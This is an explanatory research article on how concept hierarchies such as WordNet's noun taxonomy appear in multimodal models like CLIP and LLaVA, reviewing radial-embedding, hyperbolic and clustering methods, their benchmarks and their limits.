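# Concept hierarchies inside multimodal models: evidence for them and ways of recovering them

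## What is a concept hierarchy inside a multimodal model?

A concept hierarchy orders concepts from general to specific, so that each specific concept implies the more general ones. For example, every labrador is a dog, every dog is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal. People have recorded many such hierarchies as taxonomies. A widely used one is WordNet, a database of English that links each noun to more general nouns.

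A multimodal model is a neural network that handles images as well as text. Developers rarely train these models on a taxonomy, yet the vectors inside them often reflect WordNet's noun hierarchy. For example, the vector for "animal" tends to lie closer to those for "dog" and "labrador" than to the one for "truck". Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026) look for a mathematical explanation of this pattern in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*. How to interpret the pattern depends on which vectors we consider and how training produces them.

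### Image-text encoders

An image-text encoder has two networks. One turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. The output vector for a whole image or text is called its embedding. The standard example is OpenAI's CLIP.

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million images and their accompanying texts from the internet. At each step they compared every image in a batch of $N$ = 32,768 pairs with every text in the batch. $N$ of those combinations are real pairs and the other $N^2-N$, a little over a billion, are mismatches. Training pulls the embeddings of the real pairs together and pushes the mismatches apart. The loss is in effect the average error on two multiple-choice tasks, matching each image to one of the 32,768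 texts and each text to one of the images, and it contains no categories.

"Together" and "apart" here refer to cosine similarity, which for two vectors $x$ and $y$ is

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x^\top y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}.$$

The cosine similarity of two embeddings depends only on the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. After training, CLIP can sort images into classes it never had labels for, which is called zero-shot classification. It encodes each class name as text and picks the name whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image's embedding.

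A hierarchy relates concepts, but each embedding belongs to one particular photograph or sentence, so researchers need a single vector for each concept, such as "dog". Nguyen and colleagues describe two common ways to get this concept embedding: averaging the embeddings of many dog photographs, or encoding the name, for instance as "image of a dog". The two methods use different networks and may give different hierarchies. In *Explaining, Verifying, and Aligning Semantic Hierarchies in Vision-Language Model Embeddings*, Schwalbe, Keser and colleagues (2026) explain that both methods assume that one point can represent a whole concept and that cosine similarity can represent relatedness in meaning. They cite evidence that a single vector is usually a good approximation, but averaging discards information about how widely the embeddings of the dog photographs are spread.

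### Multimodal language models

A multimodal language model takes an image and a question and answers in text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced an influential one, LLaVA, which attaches CLIP's image encoder to an existing language model, Vicuna. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (Neo, Ong and colleagues, 2024) traces how a later version, LLaVA 1.5, processes an image. The model crops the image to a square and cuts it into 576 patches, and CLIP's encoder produces one vector per patch. A small adapter network (a single matrix in the original LLaVA) then converts each vector to the size that the language model uses for words. These 576 image tokens come before the words of the question, and the language model processes both in the same way.

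Each layer of the language model updates the vector at each token by adding two terms to it:

$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}.$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the activation, the vector the network computes for token $i$ at layer $l$. The term $a_i^l$ comes from attention, which computes a weight for each token up to and including the current one and mixes in information from those tokens according to their weights. The term $f_i^l$ comes from a small network that processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the activation at the final token into probabilities for the next word.

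Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's image encoder frozen while training LLaVA. They first trained only the matrix, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the matrix and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions with answers. But LLaVA uses the encoder's patch vectors, not the single image embedding that CLIP's training compares with text, so finding a hierarchy among CLIP's embeddings does not guarantee that one exists among LLaVA's image tokens.

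Other models process images differently. In Google's Gemma 3 4B, according to *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the encoder produces 4,096 patch vectors, which the model pools into 256 image tokens and passes through 34 layers. Qwen Team's *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that takes features from three different depths of the vision encoder and adds them to the activations in the first three layers of the language model. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), most models in that family have a vision encoder, but the 12B version has none and maps raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels straight into the language model with a single matrix multiplication. Because of these differences, layer number doesn't show how much processing an image has had. An image at layer 1 of LLaVA's language model has already been through a whole vision encoder,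 while an image at layer 1 of Gemma 4 12B has had almost no processing.

### What counts as a hierarchy

Schwalbe and colleagues write the parent relation as a logical implication, in which P is a parent of C if everything that is a C is also a P. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) combines such relations into a directed acyclic graph, a network of arrows from parent to child that never loops back. The graph leaves out shortcuts, so no arrow runs from "animal" to "labrador" if a path already leads there through "mammal" and "dog". A concept may have several parents, which a strict tree doesn't allow. For example, a police dog is both a dog and a working animal.

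The arrows in a concept hierarchy have a direction, which cosine similarity does not capture. Alper and Averbuch-Elor (2024), in *Emergent Visual-Semantic Hierarchies in Image-Text Representations*, point out that a goat is a type of animal but an animal is not a type of goat, yet the usual similarity measures give the same number in either order. Cosine similarity can show that "dog" and "animal" are related, but identifying the broader concept requires more information, such as each vector's distance from a fixed reference point.

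People also use the word "hierarchy" for part-whole relations. A paw is part of a dog, but being a paw doesn't imply being a dog. The two kinds of relation are easy to confuse because a photograph that shows a dog's paw nearly always shows at least part of a dog. A test that only checks whether the parent is present whenever the child is will accept "paw" as a child of "dog" as readily as "labrador". Grandien and colleagues define their relation broadly enough to make "tennis racket" a child of "tennis", because the racket is a specific aspect of the game. This definition is reasonable for organising what appears in pictures, but it is looser than the relation in WordNet's noun hierarchy, so scores under the two definitions don't mean the same thing.

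Introductions to computer vision often describe a progression over a model's layers, from simple features to complex ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces this to 2014 work by Zeiler and Fergus, who visualised the filters of an image classifier and found edges in the early layers and increasingly complex patterns in deeper ones. This progression differs from a taxonomy, which runs from general to specific. The concept "animal" is general but not simple, and an edge is simple but isn't a category that includes labradors. Finding edges before dogs therefore doesn't show whether "animal" comes before "labrador".

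### Arrangement, order and use

The claim that a multimodal model has a concept hierarchy could mean three things, and each needs its own evidence.

A concept hierarchy could mean that the vectors for labrador, dog, mammal and animal are arranged in a way that mirrors the taxonomy. Nguyen and colleagues make this precise by requiring every concept that has descendants to have a higher cosine similarity with each of them than with any concept on another branch, so "dog" must be closer to "labrador" and "corgi" than to "cat". *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (2026) describes a similar ideal, in which siblings cluster tightly around their parent but stay far enough apart to be distinguished. Evidence for such an arrangement is a measurement over many concepts, together with a null, the score the same vectors get when the hierarchy is absent by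 construction, for instance after shuffling the taxonomy. A tree diagram on its own is weak evidence, because clustering software that repeatedly merges the closest pair will return a tree for any set of vectors, even random ones.

A concept hierarchy could also be a claim about order. As a photograph passes through the layers, "animal" would become available before "dog", and "dog" before "labrador". Researchers usually test this with probes, which are small models trained on the activations at one layer to predict some property. They can train one probe per layer for each level of the taxonomy and see where accuracy rises. Another option is the logit lens, which passes an intermediate activation through the model's output vocabulary layer. Comparing levels fairly is hard because telling animals from non-animals is easier than telling a hundred breeds apart. If the classes are of equal size,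 guessing gets 50% in the first case and 1% in the second. An early rise for "animal" may only reflect an easier question, so the levels need tests of matched difficulty.

Probes are also limited because the researcher has to decide beforehand which property to look for, as *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes. A probe for "mammal" can't reveal that the model sorts animals by habitat instead. And a successful probe shows only that the information is present, and later layers may ignore it. Barez and colleagues describe how probing work in the late 2010s produced a rich catalogue of what activations contain, but they urge care in drawing conclusions from the presence of information alone.

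The remaining claim is that the model uses the hierarchy when it answers a question such as "Is there an animal in this picture?" A correct answer doesn't establish this, because the model could have a direct link from "labrador" to "animal", picked up from text, or it could respond to fur and eyes without identifying any species. The evidence has to come from interventions, in which researchers change the activations and observe the effect on the output. Neo and colleagues did this for objects in LLaVA 1.5. They replaced each of the image tokens that covered an object, and the tokens next to them, with an average token. This changed about 33 of the 576 tokens on average. The model then failed to mention the object in 72% of the descriptions that had previously named it, and it gave wrong answers to 87% of the specific questions about objects that it had previously answered correctly. Replacing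 a comparable number of random tokens had less effect.

This is good causal evidence about where the model stores information about an object, but it can't separate the levels, because erasing the labrador's patches removes labrador, dog, mammal and animal together. A test of whether the model uses the hierarchy would have to remove "dog" alone. Answers about mammals should then fail if the model reaches "mammal" through "dog", but survive if it stores the levels independently.

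None of the three claims follows from another. A model's embeddings could form a clear hierarchy while every level becomes readable at the same layer. LLaVA could answer every question about animals correctly even if its image tokens encoded only "labrador", because its language model has learned from text what labradors are.

### What "emergent" means

Researchers often call these hierarchies emergent. Alper and Averbuch-Elor use the word for an understanding that models show without being directly trained for it. The training data can still reflect a taxonomy. To gather CLIP's data, Radford and colleagues searched for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, which included all of WordNet's synsets (sets of synonyms, each standing for one concept). WordNet's vocabulary therefore helped determine the data, but the links between its entries played no part in the training objective. Captions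 also contain some hierarchy. Nguyen and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that a photograph of a labrador may come with the word "labrador", "dog" or "animal".

### Why it matters for interpretability

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the vectors inside a network represent. One popular tool, the sparse autoencoder, rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) objects that this treats the directions as an unstructured set, although their relative positions seem to carry meaning. A hierarchy would supply some of the missing structure and help researchers name what the vectors represent. Schwalbe and colleagues cluster the vectors for a set of classes, average each cluster, and label the average with the nearest WordNet term. With image vectors from SigLIP, an encoder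 of the same type as CLIP, bird and deer fell into a cluster labelled "avifaunal", which suggests that the model groups them by something other than zoology. The same procedure could show that a model groups "man" and "woman" by their hair and not as people.

A hierarchy also makes errors easier to explain. Instead of picking a class directly, one can start at the root of the tree, choose the closest branch at each step, and see which step went wrong. Mistaking a labrador for a truck is an error near the root, while mistaking it for a corgi is an error further down. Schwalbe and colleagues also allow the process to stop early when no branch fits well enough, so that a coach, which is not among the classes in their example, is labelled "vehicle" rather than "horse". However, ordinary zero-shot classification doesn't go through the tree, and the two procedures sometimes disagree. When they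 do, the path doesn't explain the model's usual answer.

The most practical use of a hierarchy is steering, which means adding or removing a direction in the activations to change the output. Grandien and colleagues note that with an unordered dictionary, someone who wants to suppress a broad concept has to find and adjust many features one at a time. With a hierarchy, they could pick "dog" and apply the change to everything below it. The change would miss any concept the graph has misplaced, such as "corgi" if it were under a parent other than "dog".

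## How is a hierarchy read out of a shared image-text space?

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so recovering a hierarchy from CLIP's embeddings requires another way to determine which of two concepts is the parent. Some researchers treat concepts as more general the closer they are to a fixed reference point. Others cluster classes by similarity and treat each cluster as the parent of its members.

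### Distance and angle from a root

Alper and Averbuch-Elor introduced the reference-point method in 2024 under the name Radial Embedding. They expected contrastive training to put general concepts in central positions. The embedding of "animal" should be close to those of "dog", "zebra" and "fish", which would place it somewhere between them.

For the reference point, or root, they chose the embedding of the empty string, because an empty caption could accompany almost any picture. If $r$ is the root and $e$ is the embedding of a text, the distance between them measures how specific the text is:

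$$d_r(e)=\|e-r\|.$$

To judge whether another text, with embedding $e'$, is a special case of the first, they use the exterior angle:

$$\Xi_r(e,e')=\arccos\big(\cos(e-r,\;e'-e)\big).$$

The exterior angle is how far a path turns at $e$ if it runs straight from the root to $e$ and then heads towards $e'$. If "goat" lies beyond "animal" in roughly the same direction from the root, the angle at "animal" is small.

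Suppose the embeddings lie on a circle of radius 1, with the root at 0°, "animal" at 40° and "goat" at 60°. "Animal" is 0.68 from the root and "goat" is 1.00, so "animal" counts as more general. A path from the root through "animal" to "goat" turns by 30° at "animal", while a path from the root through "goat" to "animal" turns by 160° at "goat". The cosine similarity between "animal" and "goat" is 0.94 in either order.

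The origin can't serve as the root, because Alper and Averbuch-Elor scale all embeddings to length 1, which puts every text at the same distance from it. When they fixed the root there anyway while fine-tuning CLIP, their test of naming both the coarse and the fine category of an image suffered badly. The share of correct first guesses was 4%, against 24% with their usual root. For vectors of length 1 the distance also has a simple reading:

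$$d_r(e)^2=2-2\cos(e,r).$$

Sorting texts by distance from the root is therefore the same as sorting them by how little they resemble an empty caption.

The method relaxes the entailment cones of Ganea and colleagues (2018), in which each concept has a cone that opens away from the root, and everything inside the cone counts as a descendant. The cones narrow with distance from the root in a way that makes the relation transitive, so if "goat" is inside the cone of "mammal" and "mammal" is inside that of "animal", "goat" is also inside that of "animal". CLIP's training doesn't enforce this, so Alper and Averbuch-Elor drop the cut-off at the cone's edge and compare the angles themselves. The resulting relation is no longer guaranteed to be transitive.

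### HierarCaps and what its scores measure

To score the method, Alper and Averbuch-Elor built HierarCaps, a dataset in which each image has four captions running from general to specific. For one image, the captions are "animal", "goat", "goat on island" and "a goat eating leaves of a lemon tree on the island".

The most specific caption in each chain comes from an existing dataset, and language models wrote the others. The researchers first prompted Llama 2 to shorten a caption, reduce it to a word or two, and then find a more general term. They filtered the chains with a model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, keeping those in which each caption followed from the more specific ones but did not imply them. Only about 900 of 5,000 captions yielded a valid chain. Llama 2 generated about 10,000 more chains from these examples. A smaller model trained on those chains wrote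 the ones for the final dataset, which has 73,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The researchers found 75% of the automatic chains fully valid, and they corrected the test set by hand.

Scoring starts by finding the text closest to an image and marking 50 evenly spaced steps from the root to that text. At each step, the procedure considers only the texts within that radius and retrieves the one most similar to the image. Precision is the share of retrieved texts that belong to the image's four captions, and recall is the share of the four that it finds. A third score, $\tau_d$, is the Kendall correlation between the captions' distances from the root and their correct order. Four captions form six pairs, so if $D$ pairs are in the wrong order,

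$$\tau_d=1-\frac{D}{3}.$$

A random order scores 0 on average. Without extra training, the base-sized CLIP scored 0.89, which means it put about one pair of captions in the wrong order for every three images. Its precision was 0.14, and its recall was 0.36, or between one and two of the four captions on average.

The high $\tau_d$ is weaker evidence than it looks. The metric uses no images, so it tests only the text encoder. Specific captions also tend to be longer, and the root is the empty string, so a model could score well if its embeddings simply moved away from the root as words were added. Alper and Averbuch-Elor checked for this on two subsets of the data, one where the two most general captions had the same number of words and one where the two most specific captions differed by at most four words. All scores stayed within 0.015 of their original values. However, they ran the check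 on a CLIP they had fine-tuned on HierarCaps, and each subset controlled for length in only one of the six pairs of captions.

Single words give a cleaner test. In HyperLex, a dataset of word pairs, people rated the degree to which one word is a type of the other. The exterior angles from the base CLIP had a rank correlation of 0.44 with those ratings, and 0.48 for nouns alone, which is evidence of a direction that length can't explain. But OpenCLIP-Huge, a much larger encoder that beats the base CLIP at matching images with captions, scored only 0.06 on HyperLex, although its $\tau_d$ on HierarCaps, which uses distance instead of angle, was 0.83. A model can evidently put captions in the right order without its angles showing which of two words is broader.

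Fine-tuning the text encoder on HierarCaps raised the base CLIP's $\tau_d$ to 0.99 and its recall to 0.47. Fine-tuning can therefore make the encoder more hierarchical, but these gains are not evidence that CLIP contained the hierarchy beforehand.

Huynh, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *ARGENT*, found other problems with the scores. Kendall correlation counts wrong pairs but ignores how wrong they are, and it can't distinguish between two models that both get the order right. Retrieval counts only an image's own four captions as correct, although "people" is a valid description of many photographs. When they removed the ten most similar competing captions for each image, the recall of a fine-tuned CLIP rose from 43% to 48%. They take this as a sign that the benchmark marks valid captions as errors. They are probably right, but removing the strongest competitors would raise recall even if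 none of those captions were valid.

The retrieval procedure also needs specific captions to match the image better than general ones, because as the radius grows, a new caption replaces the old one only if it is more similar to the image. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *HiMo-CLIP*, report that existing encoders often fail to give fuller descriptions a higher similarity to the image. Their examples are much longer than the captions in HierarCaps, so the effect may be smaller there. Where it occurs, the procedure misses the specific caption even if that caption is at the correct distance from the root.

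### Models built to be hierarchical

Alper and Averbuch-Elor also compared CLIP with MERU, a 2023 model designed to represent hierarchies. MERU puts its embeddings in hyperbolic space, a curved space where volume grows exponentially with distance from the origin, compared with only as a power of distance in ordinary (Euclidean) space. The number of nodes in a tree also grows exponentially with depth, so hyperbolic space can hold a large tree with little distortion, with general concepts near the origin and specific ones further out.

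The large version of MERU did worse than the ordinary encoders on all three HierarCaps scores. It was also weaker overall. Given a COCO caption, it found the right photograph in its top five results 32% of the time, compared with 60% for the large CLIP. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the geometry from that of general quality.

*Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2024) introduced HyCoCLIP, a hyperbolic model that also trains on image regions and the phrases that describe them. Its evaluation reversed the earlier ranking, putting both hyperbolic models ahead of CLIP on recall and order.

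| Evaluation | Model | Recall | $\tau_d$ | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alper and Averbuch-Elor | CLIP, base | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.14 |
| | MERU, large | 0.11 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| *Compositional Entailment Learning for Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* | CLIP | 0.29 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| | MERU | 0.39 | 0.84 | 0.12 |
| | HyCoCLIP | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

MERU's recall is more than three times as high in the second evaluation as in the first. Results on HierarCaps differ too much between the two papers to show whether hyperbolic training helps.

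*How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026) makes a fairer comparison by pairing hyperbolic models with Euclidean controls. One of its measures is tree-induced error, the number of steps in the class taxonomy between the predicted class and the true one. On ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, the hyperbolic MERU did slightly worse than its control, with 6.58 steps against 6.44 for the small model and 6.22 against 6.09 for the base model. But the small HyCoCLIP did slightly better than its control, with 5.85 steps against 6.03.

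One likely reason is that the curvature barely affects the trained models' embeddings. In *Is the Geometry Doing the Work?*, Kim, Kim and Jang (2026) audited seven released versions of MERU, HyCoCLIP and PHyCLIP. *Separating Angular Alignment from Radial Ordering in Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes PHyCLIP as a product of several hyperbolic spaces. The curvature's effect on an embedding depends on $u=\sqrt{c}\,\rho$, where $c$ is the curvature and $\rho$ is the embedding's distance from the origin in the model's coordinates. Lengths differ from Euclidean ones by 10% at about $u=0.84$. The largest $u$ in the audit for images was 0.37, where the difference is at most 2.2%.

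The cones fared no better. These models train with a loss that penalises a specific concept for lying outside the cone of its parent, whose half-width is

$$\omega(y)=\arcsin\left(\frac{2C}{\sqrt{\kappa}\,\|y\|}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the parent's embedding, $\kappa$ the curvature (Kim and colleagues' $c$) and $C$ a constant. Huynh and colleagues point out that with the typical values $C=0.1$ and $\kappa=0.1$, the formula works only if $\|y\|$ is at least 0.63. Below that, the software clips the half-width to 90°, and the cone becomes half the space. Training can therefore reduce the penalty by moving parents towards the origin or flattening the space, without the model learning which concept is more general. Kim and colleagues found that nearly all the cones in the released models had widened in this way. The penalty isn't the only cause, because the curvature still fell in training runs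 without the penalty.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether children lie further out than their own parents by comparing real pairs with shuffled ones. None of the released models passed. The largest gap between real and shuffled pairs was about 5 percentage points, but the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 13.5 points or more, so it could have missed a weak ordering. The audit therefore doesn't rule out a hierarchy in these models, but it makes the angles between embeddings the most likely place to find one, as in CLIP. Huynh and colleagues' proposed model, ARGENT, replaces the cones with a direct penalty on the exterior angle, but Kim and colleagues couldn't audit it because its weights weren't available.

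### Building a tree by clustering

Clustering can recover a hierarchy using only the angles between embeddings. In the version by Schwalbe and colleagues, each class starts as a single concept embedding, the average of the embeddings of its training images, texts describing it, or both. An algorithm then repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters until one remains. Each merge creates a cluster that contains the two merged ones and is therefore their parent.

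The steps are easy to follow with four classes. Suppose their centroids have these (invented) cosine similarities:

| | labrador | corgi | cat | truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| labrador | 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| corgi | 0.80 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| cat | 0.60 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.28 |
| truck | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 1 |

Labrador and corgi are the most similar pair, so they merge first. The similarity between two clusters is the average similarity over all pairs of classes with one class from each cluster. The new dog cluster has a similarity of (0.60 + 0.64)/2 = 0.62 with cat and (0.30 + 0.26)/2 = 0.28 with truck. Cat and truck also have a similarity of 0.28, so 0.62 is the highest and cat joins the dogs next. Truck joins last, at a similarity of (0.30 + 0.26 + 0.28)/3 = 0.28.

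Each parent also gets an embedding, the mean of its two children's embeddings rescaled to length 1. If $l$ and $c$ are the centroids for labrador and corgi, their parent is

$$p=\frac{l+c}{\|l+c\|},\qquad \|l+c\|=\sqrt{2+2(0.80)}\approx1.90.$$

The algorithm then computes the parent of $p$ and cat in the same way. Cat gets half the weight because the algorithm averages the two children rather than the three classes.

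To name the parents, Schwalbe and colleagues take candidates from WordNet and embed each one as an average over phrases such as "a photo of" followed by the term, a synonym or the definition. Picking the nearest candidate for each parent could give several parents the same name. Suppose $p$ has a similarity of 0.34 with "dog" and 0.29 with "animal", while the parent above it has 0.33 with "dog" and 0.31 with "animal", so both are closest to "dog". Schwalbe and colleagues therefore allow each name only once and choose the assignment with the highest total similarity. Here they would call $p$ "dog" and the parent above it "animal", because that gives a total of 0.65, while the reverse gives 0.62.

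This works well for a tree of four classes, which has three parents to name. A tree of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has 999 parents, and each needs a different name, even if people have no word for its cluster.

### Classifying by walking down the tree

The tree can also classify images, by moving from the root to the more similar child at each step. The answer can differ from that of ordinary zero-shot classification, even though both use the same class embeddings. Suppose a photograph of a cat has a similarity of 0.71 with cat, 0.70 with labrador, 0.69 with corgi and 0.30 with truck. Zero-shot classification correctly picks cat. In the tree, the photograph first goes to "animal", where it has to choose between cat, at 0.71, and the "dog" parent, at

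$$\frac{0.70+0.69}{1.90}\approx0.73.$$

The photograph goes to "dog" first and ends at labrador. It is more similar to "dog" than to either labrador or corgi because the parent's vector is rescaled. The average of the labrador and corgi vectors is shorter than 1, and stretching it to length 1 raises its similarity with everything that resembles both. A photograph near the boundary between a single class and a cluster can therefore easily end up in the cluster.

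Schwalbe and colleagues reduce such errors with early stopping. For each parent, they set a threshold that 99% of the training similarities exceed. If a new image's similarity to both children is below the threshold, the walk stops and returns the parent. With a threshold of 0.75 at "animal", the walk for the photograph above would stop there, because the photograph's similarity to the closer child is only 0.73, and it would return "animal", which is less specific than "labrador" but correct.

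They measure how well the tree represents the model's own decisions with a faithfulness ratio:

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\text{accuracy of walking the tree}}{\text{accuracy of zero-shot classification}}.$$

The ratio is easy to compute, but it is only a proxy, because it doesn't measure whether the two procedures give the same answers. If one classified half of the images correctly and the other classified only the other half correctly, the ratio would be a perfect 1 even though they disagreed on every image. A low ratio is more informative, since it means that the tree misclassifies many images the model can classify.

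### Results from 13 encoders

Schwalbe and colleagues tested 13 image-text encoders: nine versions of CLIP, two of SigLIP, and one each of ALIGN and FLAVA. They used CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small images in 10 and 100 classes), ImageNet, and CUB (images of 200 bird species). Average faithfulness was 94% on CIFAR-10, 55% on CIFAR-100, 37% on CUB, and 26% on ImageNet.

The depth of the trees explains much of the fall. The longest path averaged 6 steps for CIFAR-10 and 51 for ImageNet, while a balanced tree of 1,000 classes needs only 10. The ImageNet trees must be very lopsided, with many classes or small groups splitting off one after another. If each turn is right 97% of the time, a walk gets through 6 turns without error in 83% of cases, but through 50 turns in only 22%. On ImageNet, the average walk followed 39% of the path to the correct class before going wrong.

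Early stopping shortened the distance in the model's tree between the answer and the last correct node on the three larger datasets and made almost no difference on CIFAR-10. But Schwalbe and colleagues also measured the distance from the answer to the true class in SUMO, a taxonomy made by people, and found no significant improvement. On ImageNet, that distance was 4.4 steps with early stopping and 4.0 without.

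The choice between image and text embeddings for the classes made a large difference. The table gives averages over the 13 encoders, in percent.

| Dataset | Zero-shot, image | Zero-shot, text | Faithfulness, image | Faithfulness, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 87.9 | 83 | 96.9 | 88.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 66 | 56 | 61.2 | 36.0 |
| CUB | 75.4 | 4.4 | 56.2 | 25 |
| ImageNet | 68.5 | 62.7 | 38.4 | 5.6 |

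Schwalbe and colleagues conclude that image encoders separate classes better than text encoders, with an average accuracy of 74% against 52%. Image encoders do better on every dataset, but most of the gap comes from the bird dataset, CUB. Without it, the gap shrinks from 22 points to about 7. The text encoders' 4.4% accuracy on CUB may have more to do with the bird descriptions, which a language model helped to write, than with the encoders themselves. Image centroids also have an advantage because they come from labelled training photographs, so comparing a new photograph with them isn't zero-shot classification in the usual sense.

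Text embeddings gave trees that agreed slightly better with human taxonomies. To measure this, Schwalbe and colleagues matched every parent in a tree to the lowest common ancestor of its classes in SUMO, OpenCyc or Yago, three large databases of general knowledge. They then scored each link by the length $\delta$ of the path from the parent's match down to the child's:

$$S=\min\left(1,\frac{1}{0.5\,\delta}\right),$$

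or 0 if there was no such path. Links of one or two steps get full marks. On average, text trees scored 0.015 higher than image trees on a scale from 0 to 1. The difference is statistically significant but tiny, and it wasn't uniform. On CIFAR-10, for instance, text trees scored 0.798 against SUMO and image trees 0.802.

High scores on this measure are also weak evidence that the algorithm grouped the classes well. If the taxonomy is a strict tree, the common ancestor of a group of classes is always at or above the common ancestor of any part of the group. A downward path therefore exists however badly the classes are grouped, and only long jumps lower the score. This may be why the text trees for CUB scored 0.98 against SUMO even though the same embeddings barely separated the bird classes.

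The two encoders of a single model produce very different hierarchies. Schwalbe and colleagues compared the encoders' trees by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one tree into the other, scaled to run from 0 to 1. The average distances ranged from 0.56 to 0.65, while two random trees with 1,000 classes differ by about 0.54. Edit distance is a crude measure, since moving one large branch can require many changes. Even so, training that matches photographs to captions doesn't seem to give the two encoders the same hierarchy.

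Schwalbe and colleagues also report a trade-off between accuracy and agreement with human taxonomies. Across 156 experiments, the correlation between the two was −0.46 for SUMO, −0.30 for Yago and −0.22 for OpenCyc. But these figures pool all the datasets. Accuracy was highest on CIFAR-10, where agreement was low, and low on CUB, where agreement was almost perfect, which alone could produce a negative correlation. The trade-off largely disappears in comparisons between models, and the most accurate model, the higher-resolution SigLIP, also agreed best with SUMO and Yago.

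They also tried changing the tree directly, by training a small network to move the embeddings towards a chosen hierarchy. When the target was a tree consistent with SUMO, the accuracy of one large CLIP model on CIFAR-10 fell from 96% to 84%. Most of this loss seems to come from moving the embeddings at all, rather than from following human categories, because merely swapping two classes in the model's own tree reduced accuracy to 86%.

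### Why a good tree can look wrong

A tree can describe an encoder accurately and still look wrong to people, because people and encoders group things for different reasons. Zoologists group animals by descent. CLIP is trained only to match photographs with their captions, so a shared forest background may bring two animals closer together in its embeddings than shared ancestry does. If so, a tree that puts bird and deer in one cluster, as SigLIP's image embeddings do, describes the model correctly. Rearranging the tree to fit zoology would make it look better but explain less about the model.

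The reverse happens too. On ImageNet, text trees agreed with Yago slightly better than image trees did (0.795 against 0.775). But classifying images by walking down the text trees kept less than 6% of the model's zero-shot accuracy, so these trees would be a poor guide to the model's decisions.

The method can also produce odd groups by itself. It allows exactly two branches at every merge, so if labrador, corgi and poodle were equally similar, it would still have to join two of them first and find a name for the pair. WordNet can list all three under "dog". The groups also depend on the set of classes. If the set has many animals and one vehicle, the vehicle must eventually join a cluster of animals. A separate test is needed to check whether the similarities resemble a tree at all.

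Representing each class by a single point, its centroid, also leaves out how varied the class is. If one class is much more varied than its neighbour, the boundary halfway between their centroids is in the wrong place, and some photographs are sent down the wrong branch of the tree. Schwalbe and colleagues suggest representing each concept by a distribution instead.

The radial method also gives each text a single point, and it assumes that one root suits every subject. "Animal" and "vehicle" should both be closer to the empty string than their subtypes are, but nothing in CLIP's training requires general concepts from different fields to be at similar distances from it. The HierarCaps scores don't test this, because $\tau_d$ compares only captions of the same image. They also don't test branching, because each image has a single chain of captions. A model could order every chain perfectly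 and still put "animal" closer to "truck" than to "goat". Hierarchical angular separation, a stricter criterion from Nguyen and colleagues, would detect this failure.

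## Does the hierarchy come from the pictures, the language or the training?

The hierarchy in CLIP's embeddings could come from the photographs, if pictures of dogs resemble each other more than they resemble pictures of trucks. It could also come from the captions, because people use "dog" and "animal" for many of the same photographs. Or training could create an arrangement that was in neither the pictures nor the words. Measuring the hierarchy before and after training, separately for images and text, helps to distinguish these three explanations.

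### A test for branches

Nguyen and colleagues take these measurements using hierarchical angular separation, which requires "dog", for instance, to be closer to "labrador" than to "cat". In symbols, every concept $u$, each of its descendants $v$ and each concept $w$ on another branch must satisfy

$$\cos(h_u,h_v)>\cos(h_u,h_w).$$

The ancestors of $u$ don't count as another branch, so "dog" may be closer to "mammal" than to "labrador".

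Real embeddings break this rule in places, so Nguyen and colleagues measure how often. For each concept, the violation percentage is the share of off-branch concepts that are at least as similar to it as its least similar descendant. Suppose "dog" has a similarity of 0.90 with labrador, 0.80 with corgi and 0.60 with poodle, and its off-branch similarities are 0.65 with cat, 0.55 with horse, 0.30 with truck and 0.25 with chair. Only cat reaches 0.60, so the violation percentage at "dog" is 25%. If poodle were at 0.50 instead, horse would count too and the percentage would be 50%. Because a single odd descendant can change the result this much, Nguyen and colleagues set the threshold on real data at the 95th percentile of the descendants' angles, which ignores the most extreme ones.

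If the similarities were random, an off-branch concept would have a higher similarity than the lowest-scoring of $n$ descendants with probability $n/(n+1)$. Chance level on this measure is therefore 75% for three descendants, rather than 50%.

### Hierarchy in raw pixels

Nguyen and colleagues used the ImageNet training photographs, with WordNet as the reference taxonomy, to compare four kinds of vectors. These were the raw pixels (150,528 numbers per cropped photograph), the output of a CLIP image encoder with random weights, the output of OpenAI's trained CLIP, and random vectors unrelated to the photographs. For each kind, they also computed a null by shuffling the classes' positions in the taxonomy. The table gives the average violation percentages.

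| Vectors | True taxonomy | Shuffled taxonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained encoder | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Trained CLIP | 3.0 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Raw pixels have about half as many violations under the true taxonomy as under a shuffled one, so some of the hierarchy is already in the photographs. All six untrained encoder architectures in the study preserve this hierarchy but don't add to it. Training removes most of the remaining violations.

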